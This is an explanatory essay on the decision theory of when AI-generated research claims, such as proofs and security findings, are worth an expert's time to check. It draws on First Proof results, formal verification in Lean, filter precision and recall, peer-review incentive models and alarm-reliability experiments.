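# How Accurate AI Research Claims Must Be Before Experts Will Check Them

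## Why expert attention limits the use of AI research claims

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs of open mathematical problems, report security flaws in software, propose hypotheses and draft whole papers. Each of these outputs contains at least one *claim*, a single assertion that somebody can check, for example that a theorem holds, that a program has a certain flaw, or that an experiment had a certain outcome. Many of these claims are right, but many others are wrong and look just like the right ones, so nobody can safely build on any of them until an expert has checked which are right.

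Few people can sort correct AI research claims from incorrect ones, and they have other work. The practical question is what share of a system's claims must be right before they are worth an expert's time to check, and how many doubtful claims the system should hold back to reach that share.

### Cheap to produce, slow to check

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that in an October 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered ten problems for $36 in total and got seven right. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the work of all five competing systems. They spent sixty expert-days on at most fifty solutions, or more than a day per solution, while Astra's solutions cost an average of $3.60 each to produce. The reviewers also graded exposition and citations, so checking correctness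 alone would have taken less time, but that time would still have cost far more than $3.60 per solution.

AI proofs are hard to check partly because of the kind of mistakes they contain. OpenAI and Google entered the project's first round, and in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that their models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The faulty proofs would cite a real result as if it were stronger than it is, or contain a fatal error deep in a tedious calculation. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

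Ordinary scientific publishing has the same imbalance on a larger scale. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, searched 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) for statistical traces of AI-assisted writing. After authors posted their first such paper, their output rose by 36 to 60 percent, depending on the repository, relative to similar authors who had not adopted the tools. This does not prove that the tools caused the rise, because authors who were about to write more may also have been more likely to adopt them. The data end in June 2024, before the much stronger models of the last two years.

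Reviewing has not kept pace with submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites records from a major submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. These changes roughly cancel out, so reviewers in that system seem to agree to about as many reviews as before, or slightly more. Meanwhile, submissions to Elsevier, a large publisher, rose from 3.5 million articles in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Checking also takes up authors' time. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of the scientists who said AI saves them time spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

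If a researcher can write *k* times as many plausible papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking time available per paper falls to about 1/*k* of what it was (*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, 2026). In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) studies this problem with an economic model in which readers can ignore a paper, trust it unread, or use some of their limited attention to check it. As the effort of writing a paper falls towards zero, the number of papers grows without bound, but readers' attention limits how many they can check, so the share of papers checked also falls towards zero. Readers then rely on reputation, believing established authors without checking and ignoring unknown ones. The model assumes that checks are always correct. Real reviewers make mistakes, but Kuhle shows that imperfect checking leads to the same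 result. The share of papers checked rises only if the attention needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

### Why polish no longer helps

Writing a coherent manuscript used to take effort, so readers could treat a coherent manuscript as weak evidence that somebody had taken care. Kusumegi and colleagues tested how well one version of this signal has held up. They scored each abstract for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without traces of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, which makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of the publication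 measure.

Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a human author's struggle with a proof leaves marks on the page, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI system can polish these marks away, so that hard and routine steps read equally smoothly. Referees for *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly met AI proofs that treated routine parts in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest step with a phrase like "standard arguments". A reader who takes detail as a sign of care will then read the hardest step less carefully.

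### One batch of 100 claims

Suppose an AI system produces 100 proofs of open problems, of which 30 are right, and nobody yet knows which. The *base rate*, the share of claims that are right before any filtering, is 30 percent. The other 70 proofs are *false positives*, wrong claims presented as right. If an expert needs a day to decide whether one proof is right, that day is the *checking cost*, which in other fields may also include money and materials.

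A filter can screen the system's claims before they reach the expert. The filter may be a *verifier*, a program or model that passes or rejects each claim. In *self-filtering*, the system itself withholds claims it rates as too likely to be wrong. Either kind of filtering can be measured by its *precision*, the share of claims reaching the expert that are right, and its *recall*, the share of all right claims that reach the expert.

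| Filter | Claims the expert receives | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 100% |
| Moderate | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 80% |
| Strict | 15 | 14 | 1 | 93% | 47% |

Without a filter, the expert works for 100 days and finds 30 right proofs. The moderate filter saves 60 of those days and loses 6 right proofs, which seems worthwhile in most circumstances. The strict filter saves another 25 days but loses 10 more right proofs. In total it rejects 16 of the 30, a *false-rejection rate* of 53 percent, and the expert doesn't know which ones because nobody reads the rejected proofs. Few people will mind if the 30 proofs settle minor lemmas, but if one of them settles a famous conjecture, the strict filter has about an even chance of discarding it.

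Real filters can be even stricter. *QED* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI models that writes proofs and checks them itself. In one configuration, its verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists accepted all 17. The observed precision was therefore 100 percent, but the sample is small. A filter with a true precision of 84 percent would still get all 17 proofs correct about one time in twenty. Calculating recall would also require knowing how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

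One obvious way to filter claims is by the system's own stated confidence. A system has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it marks "90 percent" are correct. Filtering also requires confidence to be clearly higher for right claims than for wrong ones. If 30 percent of the proofs in a batch are correct, a system that marks every proof "30 percent" is perfectly calibrated but gives the expert no reason to read one before another.

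A model may also *abstain* from making a claim, either by declining to answer or by reporting that it found no solution. An abstention takes an expert almost no time to read.

### Correct, intended, new, important

An expert who takes up a claim has to settle whether it is correct, whether it answers the question people intended, whether it is new, and whether it matters. So far "right" has meant only the first of these. A claim can easily pass some of these tests and fail others, and each test calls for a different kind of work.

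Machines have changed the checking of correctness most. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out so that a computer can check it. When Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts a proof, the theorem as stated follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file relies on. This can reduce checking time enormously. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, as some seventeen million lines of Lean written with Anthropic's model Claude. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that volunteers re-ran the check on their own machines and that within a day the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result. At that point, nobody had written the argument out for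 human readers.

A kernel alone cannot settle whether a claim answers the intended question, because that depends on what the claim means. The Riemann hypothesis is an example. It concerns the zeta function, which has no value at the point 1, but Lean's library assigns one there for convenience. An early formal statement of the hypothesis depended on that arbitrary value. Fukui explains that if the value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false, and mathematicians would have learned nothing about prime numbers from a flawless formal disproof. Experts showed that the value is not zero and rewrote the statement to exclude the point, years before Alpöge's proof arrived. In experimental science, a computer can similarly re-run an analysis, but somebody still has to judge whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to measure.

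Judging whether a result is new requires knowing the literature, and mistakes can be embarrassing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of those problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Novelty is also hard to check automatically. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows that if a theorem counts as new whenever Mathlib does not contain it, trivial theorems pass as discoveries, and so do results that mathematicians have published only in ordinary prose. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a collection of AI-guided results in one branch of analysis, treats its own claims of novelty as provisional until specialists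 have looked further.

None of this shows that a claim is important. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) points out that a correct proof may establish a proposition that is relevant to nothing mathematicians value. Nobody needed a referee to say that the Riemann hypothesis was important, but somebody has to judge the importance of most claims, and this is often the quickest of the four judgements. In interviews that Fukui cites, editors of leading mathematics journals describe asking for quick opinions on importance before the slow check of correctness. That order makes sense because there is little reason to spend a day verifying a proof that nobody would use.

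A quoted precision therefore needs a label that defines success. Of the 15 proofs that survive the strict filter in the table, 14 are correct. Suppose that 12 of those answer the intended question, 8 of the 12 are new, and 3 of the 8 matter to the expert. Precision is then 93 percent if success means a correct proof, and 20 percent if it means a proof that meets all four criteria.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

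AI developers usually report *accuracy* on a benchmark, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system solves. Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as an abstention, although a wrong answer takes up an expert's time. Suppose one system answers all ten problems in a test and gets six right, while another answers only five and gets all five right. The first system has higher accuracy, 60 percent to 50, but it also produces four wrong proofs that somebody must read and refute. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 60 percent, compared with 100 percent for the second system. In October 2026, First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers to give systems an incentive to abstain when they would otherwise be wrong.

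Precision measured on one set of problems does not carry over to another. The moderate filter in the table passes 24 of 30 right claims and 16 of 70 wrong ones, so its precision is 60 percent. On a harder batch, with only 5 right claims in 100, the same rates would pass 4 right claims and about 22 wrong ones, and precision would drop to about 15 percent. Benchmark problems tend to yield a larger share of right claims than open problems do. First Proof's October problems all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, whereas an open problem may have no short solution, and the statement to be proved may even be false.

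The two numbers also leave out the work of checking a claim and the value of a correct one. An expert may gladly check reports of serious flaws in widely used software even if only one in twenty is right, provided each takes a minute to confirm. A claim that takes six months of laboratory work to test must be much more likely to be right, unless the discovery would be very valuable. The *break-even precision* is the share of claims that must be right for the expected value of checking to equal the time and resources it takes. It depends on the field and the claim as much as on the AI system.

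## When a claim is worth checking: the decision theory

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. The standard method is to calculate each action's *expected value*, by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding these up, and then choose the action with the highest expected value. This method gives the break-even precision for an AI research claim from only a few numbers.

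### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is right, *V* the value of confirming it if it is right, and *c* the checking cost. Suppose for now that checks never give the wrong verdict. Checking then has an expected value of *pV* − *c*, which is positive when

*p* > *c*/*V*.

If a correct claim is worth $20,000 and a check costs $1,000, the break-even precision is 5 percent. At that precision, an expert spends an average of $20,000 checking twenty claims to find one that is correct. The break-even precision depends only on the ratio of cost to value, so it is also 5 percent for a claim that would be worth $2 million if correct and takes $100,000 of laboratory work to test.

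Kuhle adds *D*, the damage from relying on a wrong claim, to cover readers who trust a claim without checking it. Trusting saves the checking cost but brings an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, so checking is better than trusting only while *p* is below 1 − *c*/*D*. If *D* is $40,000, the expert in the example should ignore claims below 5 percent, check those between 5 and 97.5 percent, and trust those above 97.5 percent. A more expensive check narrows the middle range from both ends. When a check costs about $13,300, the range disappears, and the expert should trust claims that are more than two-thirds likely to be right and ignore all others.

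If the expert could spend the same day on something else for a net gain of *u*, checking has to beat that gain, and the break-even precision becomes (*c* + *u*)/*V*. With *u* at $1,000, it doubles from 5 to 10 percent. For a mathematician, *u* may be the value of a day on their own research. For somebody working through a queue of AI claims, it is often the value of checking the best claim still waiting, so a claim can stop being worth checking just because better ones have arrived. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, shows that when checking costs much more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many checks people can complete. From here on, *c* includes *u*.

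### When the check itself can fail

Experts make mistakes in both directions. Suppose they miss a share *a* of right claims and accept a share *b* of wrong ones, and each wrong claim they accept causes a loss *L*, perhaps because colleagues build on it. The expected value of checking is then

*p*(1 − *a*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*bL* − *c*,

and solving for *p* gives the new condition for a check to be worthwhile:

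*p* > (*c* + *bL*) / ((1 − *a*)*V* + *bL*).

In the running example, missing one right claim in ten raises the break-even precision only from 5 to 5.6 percent. If the expert also accepts one wrong claim in twenty, losing $40,000 each time, the break-even precision rises to 15 percent. Wrong acceptances matter this much because, at a base rate of 5 percent, the expert checks nineteen wrong claims for every right one. Even if checking were free, the break-even precision would be 10 percent, because below that level the losses from accepting wrong claims would exceed the value of the right ones.

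Doctors have used this reasoning for decades to decide when to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) introduced a "testing" threshold, and *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) sets out the expected losses behind it. The medical threshold becomes the formula above when we replace a sick patient with a right claim and unnecessary treatment with acceptance of a wrong claim.

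The medical literature also shows that the threshold for using the same test can vary widely between patients. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study that gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers used the clinicians' choices to calculate how probable tuberculosis had to be before a particular rapid test was worth using. The threshold was 8.2 percent for a stable patient in hospital and 0.08 percent for an unstable one. These figures ignore the cost of the test, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from what was at stake for the patient.

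People may also set their thresholds too high. In studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, most clinicians said they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis below a probability of 20 to 50 percent, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2 to 3 percent. One likely reason is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, build this regret into the threshold formula and find that doctors who feel the harms of testing and treatment more strongly than the benefits need more certainty before they order a test. A referee who would be embarrassed to endorse a false proof, but would never hear about a correct one left unread, has a similar reason to demand too much certainty. None of these studies examined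 research claims, and the size of the gap may be quite different there.

### A claim worth checking at long odds

In October 2026 an AI system produced a claim that was worth checking even if it was very unlikely to be right. It concerned the elliptic curves in a widely used US digital signature standard, published by NIST in 2000. Each curve comes from a 20-byte "seed". The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves it could break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best account until then was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

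Claude answered that the seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock time. Anybody can test this by starting the generator at the stated second and comparing its output with the published seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate version of the procedure to verify the claim. A wrong procedure would almost certainly fail to reproduce even one seed, because a 20-byte string has about 10^48 possible values. In this case, *a* and *b* in the formula are practically zero.

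In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered $12,288, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity, which is a rough measure of what the answer is worth. If writing a test program takes an hour of a programmer's time, at $150, the break-even precision is about 1.2 percent. If the claim comes with a program that takes a minute to run, the break-even precision drops to 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. Automatic checking lowers it much further. For example, Valsorda presented the bounty as a password-cracking challenge, in which a computer tries huge numbers of phrases, each with almost no chance of being right.

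The same check left some questions unanswered. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones were left out. The check also doesn't show whether the NSA could have planted a weakness, which needs a separate argument. Cryptographers had described a hypothetical attack that required 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, and Valsorda calculates that choosing among timestamps and early candidates would have allowed barely 30.

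Most research claims don't come with a program that can show whether they are true. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) collects evidence that checking prose claims takes a lot of work for AI systems as well as for people, and becomes harder when the checker must also find the relevant evidence. A sender can therefore lower the break-even precision, without being right more often, by attaching the data, code or exact references that a checker would otherwise have to look for.

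### Reviews per right claim

Precision is easier to relate to an expert's working week when expressed as a number of reviews. *Utility of pre-operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri-operative blood tests* explains a threshold of 0.1 percent as accepting up to 999 unnecessary tests on hospital patients for each necessary one. Likewise, an expert with a break-even precision of 5 percent should be willing to check up to 19 wrong claims for each right one.

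Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of reviews when a filter comes first. Let *p* now be the base rate, *f* the filter's false-rejection rate, and *s* the share of wrong claims that it rejects. Of all the claims a system produces, a share *p*(1 − *f*) are right and pass the filter, while (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) are wrong and pass. Dividing everything that passes by the right claims that pass gives

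reviews per right claim = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

The 1 counts the review of the right claim, and the rest counts the wrong claims reviewed along the way. The whole expression equals 1 divided by the precision after filtering, or 1/*p* without a filter.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 claims are right, a base rate of 5 percent, and that each of two filters wrongly rejects 5 percent of the right ones.

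| Filter | Right claims passed | Wrong claims passed | Reviews per right claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Rejects 80% of wrong claims | 95 | 380 | 5 |
| Rejects 95% of wrong claims | 95 | 95 | 2 |

Improving the filter from 80 to 95 percent removes three-quarters of the wrong claims that still reach the expert. A further improvement to 99 percent would help much less, because half of the expert's reviews already go to right claims, and each right claim needs at least one review. At a base rate of 1 percent, the 80 and 95 percent filters would leave about 22 and 6 reviews per right claim, compared with 100 for the unfiltered batch.

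The break-even rule also applies to the claims a filter rejects. The filter that rejects 80 percent of wrong claims rejects 1,525 claims in total, 5 of which are right. Finding one of those 5 takes 305 reviews on average, which costs $305,000 at $1,000 per review. An expert should therefore skip the rejected claims if a right claim is worth $20,000. At $500,000, the expert should check every claim and use the filter only to decide which to read first.

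Nie and colleagues propose that a filter should reject as many wrong claims as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit, and they designed their verifier, OSVerify, to do this. They point out that accuracy is a poor target when right claims are rare, because if only 5 percent of claims are right, a filter that rejects everything is 95 percent accurate. Limiting false rejections rules out such a filter, but the best limit depends on *V* and *c*.

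The formula counts reviews rather than hours, and a wrong claim may take more or less time to review than a right one. An expert can reject a proof after finding a fatal error on the second page, but must read a correct proof to the end. A good filter, however, removes the obvious errors first. The wrong claims that survive may take longer to refute and be more likely to fool the expert, so *c* and *b* can both rise after filtering, and the number of reviews then understates the remaining work.

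### Which claim to check first

A cut-off only decides whether a claim is worth checking. An expert who has more worthwhile claims than time also has to decide which to check first. Suppose an expert has ten days, each check takes a day, and 100 claims are waiting. Ten of them have a 60 percent chance of being right and the other ninety have a 6 percent chance. If break-even is 5 percent, all 100 pass the cut-off. Checking ten at random finds 1.1 right claims on average, while checking the ten most promising finds 6. To let experts rank claims this way, a filter has to give each claim a score rather than only pass or reject it.

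The most probable claim is not always the best one to start with. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considers a searcher, Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and holds an uncertain prize, and at the end Pandora keeps only the best prize found. Weitzman gives every box a *reservation value*, the size of a guaranteed prize that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. For a claim worth *V* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, an expert who already holds a prize *z* gains *V* − *z* if the claim is right. The expected gain equals the checking cost when *p*(*V* − *z*) = *c*, so

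*z* = *V* − *c*/*p*.

The optimal rule is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The break-even rule is the special case where an expert has found nothing yet and should check a claim only if *z* > 0, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*V*.

Suppose an AI system proposes two ways to make the same chemical, and a company will use only one of them. Method A has a 60 percent chance of working and would be worth 10. Method B has a 10 percent chance and would be worth 50. Testing either costs 2. The company should test B first because its reservation value is 30, compared with about 6.7 for A, even though A has the higher expected net gain when tested alone (4, compared with 3 for B). Starting with B yields an average net gain of 6.6, compared with 6.4 for starting with A. Starting with B is better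 because the company can skip testing A if B works, whereas B would still be worth testing if A worked.

If all the claims have the same value, as when several systems send proofs of one theorem, the rule is to start with the claim that has the highest probability of being right per unit of checking effort. If pages are a fair guide to effort, a five-page proof with a 20 percent chance of being right should come before a sixty-page proof with a 50 percent chance.

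Weitzman's rule doesn't suit every search. If the company has time for only one test, it should choose A, and Weitzman notes that the rule can fail when Pandora may open only some of the boxes. The rule also doesn't cover searches in which every prize counts, which *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) describes as a large and important class of applications. An expert reading proofs of unrelated theorems is doing this kind of search, because finding one correct proof doesn't make the others less valuable. The expert would naturally rank the proofs by expected value per hour of checking, which favours long shots less than Weitzman's rule does. The rule is therefore more useful for choosing among rival answers to one question than among unrelated claims.

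### Learning from a source's record

All of these rules need a value for *p*, and an expert's main evidence for it is often how the source's earlier claims turned out. A simple way to update *p* is to give a new source an imaginary record and add its real results. Suppose the imaginary record is one right claim in ten, so *p* starts at 10 percent. If three of the first ten real claims are right, the combined record is four in twenty, and *p* rises to 20 percent. If all ten are wrong, the record is one in twenty, and *p* falls to 5 percent. An expert who is surer of the starting value would use a larger imaginary record. With ten right claims in a hundred, the same ten failures would lower *p* only to about 9 percent.

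An expert whose break-even precision is a little above 5 percent would now stop reading. That could easily be a mistake, because a source that is right 15 percent of the time will still send ten wrong claims in a row about one time in five. Once the expert stops checking, no new evidence can correct the low estimate, and the expert may ignore the source for good. The first few checks of an unknown source are therefore more valuable than *c*/*V* implies, since each one also helps the expert decide what to do with later claims. It can make sense to check some claims from a new source even when its estimated precision is below break-even, and to sample an abandoned source again occasionally.

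A track record also applies only to similar claims from the same system. GPT-6 Astra's seven right answers out of ten in First Proof's October test would raise this expert's estimate from 10 to 40 percent, but only for problems like First Proof's. The expert would need a new estimate for a new model or a new way of choosing which outputs to send.

### Why senders send too much

The person who sends a claim usually doesn't pay for the check. Suppose a claim costs $4 to generate, about what Astra's solutions cost, and would bring its sender $2,000 in prizes or reputation if confirmed. The sender profits on average from generating any claim with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being right. Once the claim exists, sending it costs almost nothing, so the sender gains by submitting it however unlikely it is. A claim with a 1 percent chance of being right is worth $20 to the sender on average,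 but the expert in the running example, who spends $1,000 to check it and gains $20,000 if it is right, loses $800 on average. Nie and colleagues cite Henry Cohn's September 2026 warning that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them can shift substantial work onto the research community.

In this example, a penalty of about $105 for wrong claims would discourage senders from submitting claims with less than a 5 percent chance of being right, because a 5 percent chance of gaining $2,000 balances a 95 percent chance of paying $105. That is only about a tenth of the cost of a check. The penalty could be a lost deposit or a loss of reputation, and scoring rules that reward a model for abstaining work on the same principle. A penalty works only if senders have a realistic idea of their chances, because someone who believes that a worthless proof is 90 percent likely to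 be right will still risk $105.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a related incentive for authors. It starts from "verification pressure", which is the number of claims arriving per year, multiplied by the resources needed for a decisive check and divided by the yearly capacity for checking. The model counts a check as needing more resources if its evidence is less decisive, so even a simulation that is easy to run can count as resource-intensive. Reviewers can check every claim if the pressure is 1 or less. At a pressure of 4, they can check only a quarter of the claims and judge the rest by proxies such as small benchmark gains or an appearance of technical depth.

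The model then asks how closely reviewers' scores follow the true value of papers. Let *q* be the share of claims that reviewers check, and *r* the variance of the errors in proxy judgements divided by the variance in true value. The correlation between score and true value is

1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*).

With *r* equal to 1, this correlation is 0.89 when reviewers check half the claims and 0.74 when they check a tenth. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the formula treats every score as a blend of checking and proxy judgement, whereas You and colleagues describe reviewers as checking some papers and not others. If reviewers either check a paper or judge it by proxy, the square disappears from the formula, and the correlations fall to 0.82 and 0.73.

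Authors in the model divide their effort between making a paper true and polishing it to look good. Polish is rewarded only when reviewers rely on proxies instead of checking, so its return is (1 − *q*)*γ*, where *q* is the share of papers reviewers check and *γ* measures how well polish works when they don't. Suppose the first hour of honest work brings an author 0.6 units of reward and *γ* is 0.8. If reviewers check half the papers, an hour of polish brings 0.4, so authors still have a reason to do honest work. If reviewers check a fifth, an hour of polish brings 0.64. Since further hours of honest work bring no more than the first, a self-interested author then puts all effort into polish. This condition does not depend on *r*, so authors could already have no reason to make their papers true, even at a respected journal whose scores still track the truth well.

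You and colleagues conclude that peer review will collapse unless checking capacity grows, and that AI should expand this capacity by running code and testing claims instead of imitating human reviewers' scores. They also recommend random audits of accepted papers, since even a small chance of a thorough check makes fragile results a liability for authors. Their model supports the direction of this argument better than its certainty, because it assumes that authors lose nothing if others later find an error and that they care only about their scores. Audits would change the first assumption, and many scientists already care about more than their scores.

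### Unknown values and shared errors

To use *c*/*V*, an expert must estimate *V* before the check. This is sometimes easy, as for a proof of a famous conjecture, but the value of most claims depends on whether they are new and on what others later do with them. An expert who knows only an average value can still apply the rule if the average covers only the claims that turn out to be right. Suppose half of a batch consists of modest claims, worth 10 each if right, with a 10 percent chance of being right, and the other half of spectacular ones, worth 1,000 each if right, with a 0.1 percent chance. Multiplying the average probability, about 5 percent, by the average stated value, 505, gives about 25 per check. The true expected value is only 1 per check, because the valuable claims are almost never right. This mistake is easier to make with AI systems that can produce a spectacular claim as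 easily as a modest one.

Errors within a batch are also often related. Twenty independent proofs, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, have a 36 percent chance of containing no correct proof. If all twenty rely on one doubtful lemma, and are right exactly when it holds, that chance rises to 95 percent. The break-even rule gives the same result in both cases because the average number of correct proofs is the same. But in the second case an expert should check the lemma first, which will usually save nineteen further checks. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes whose contents reveal something about the others, but saw no simple rule for doing so except in the most elementary cases.

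Related errors also make a track record less informative. If the verdicts on ten claims from one batch have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide less information about the source's general reliability than three independent verdicts would. An expert deciding whether a system is worth reading should therefore check a few claims from each of several batches rather than ten from one.

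## Experiments on people who face many false alarms

The break-even rule sets out when an expert should check a claim, but people may not follow it. Psychologists have tested how people treat unreliable sources, mostly with alarms in simulated cockpits and control rooms. An alarm resembles an AI research claim because the person who receives it can act on it, ignore it or check it first. An alarm system's precision is the share of its alarms that are genuine.

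### The 70 percent estimate

The best-known figure in this field comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who reported in 2007 that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without a faulty aid, and could always see the raw information behind its advice. A comparison usually scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

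Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65 percent, but the interval now ran from 39 to 72 percent. All the harmful effects came from two studies that one research group ran with similar flight simulations. Without those two studies, the line would not cross zero.

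The 70 percent also refers to *reliability*, the share of all an aid's decisions that are right, including its decisions to stay silent. This can differ greatly from precision. On the harder batch in the first section, the moderate filter classifies about 77 of the 100 claims correctly, above the 70 percent threshold, but its precision is only 15 percent. Similarly, the aviation agency's system for predicting aircraft conflicts did well against the 65 percent mark when the analysts counted a large set of cases where it had correctly stayed silent, and badly when they counted none.

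Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped. The effect clearly depended a great deal on the task. In one visual search experiment, an aid with a precision of 23 percent improved performance by between one and two standard deviations. In a flight simulation, an aid with a precision of 56 percent worsened performance by more than two standard deviations.

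Another reason not to use 70 percent as a target for research claims is that the participants could already do the task fairly well alone, so a poor aid could easily make them worse. An expert who receives a proof of an open problem usually has no proof of their own, so a source that is right much less often than 70 percent of the time may still be useful.

### False alarms compared with misses

Some experiments have tested whether false alarms do more harm than missed problems. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms of different quality. Participants knew in advance what kind of mistake their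 alarm made.

| Alarm | Share of alarms that were genuine | Failures missed by the alarm | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 0 of 40 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 32 of 40 | 0.88 seconds |

Both faulty alarms were 60 percent reliable. Students whose alarm often missed failures did about as well on the gauge as students without an alarm. Those who received many false alarms took more than twice as long to respond to failures as students without an alarm, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, even though silence always meant the gauge was safe. The false alarms seem to have made them distrust the silence too. An expert who receives many bad proofs that have passed a filter might similarly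 begin to doubt the filter's rejections.

This result comes from groups of only about eight students, and other experiments contradict it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts with an alarm that was 75 percent reliable. They performed better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common. False alarms are therefore not always worse than misses, even when reliability is the same.

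### Ignoring alarms or checking them

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore genuine ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and decided which containers of the finished product needed reworking. An alarm flagged 80 percent of the faulty containers and 40 percent of the good ones. The researchers varied its precision from 10 to 90 percent only by changing how many containers were faulty, so the alarm distinguished faulty containers from good ones equally well in every group.

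In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was genuine. When precision was 50 percent or lower, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine in ten alarms. This was sensible because the experiment penalised responding to a false alarm and ignoring a genuine one equally. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, but they would have made fewer mistakes by ignoring every alarm when precision was below 50 percent.

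In the second experiment, students could check a container in about eight seconds by opening an image that always showed the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at a precision of 10 percent, students checked most alarms, and they decided correctly on about 98 percent of the flagged containers. In the third experiment, a check took nearly twice as long, about 14 seconds, but this made little difference. In the fourth, students had another task to do at the same time, and they ignored most alarms at a precision of 10 percent. At 30 percent, checking was still their most common response.

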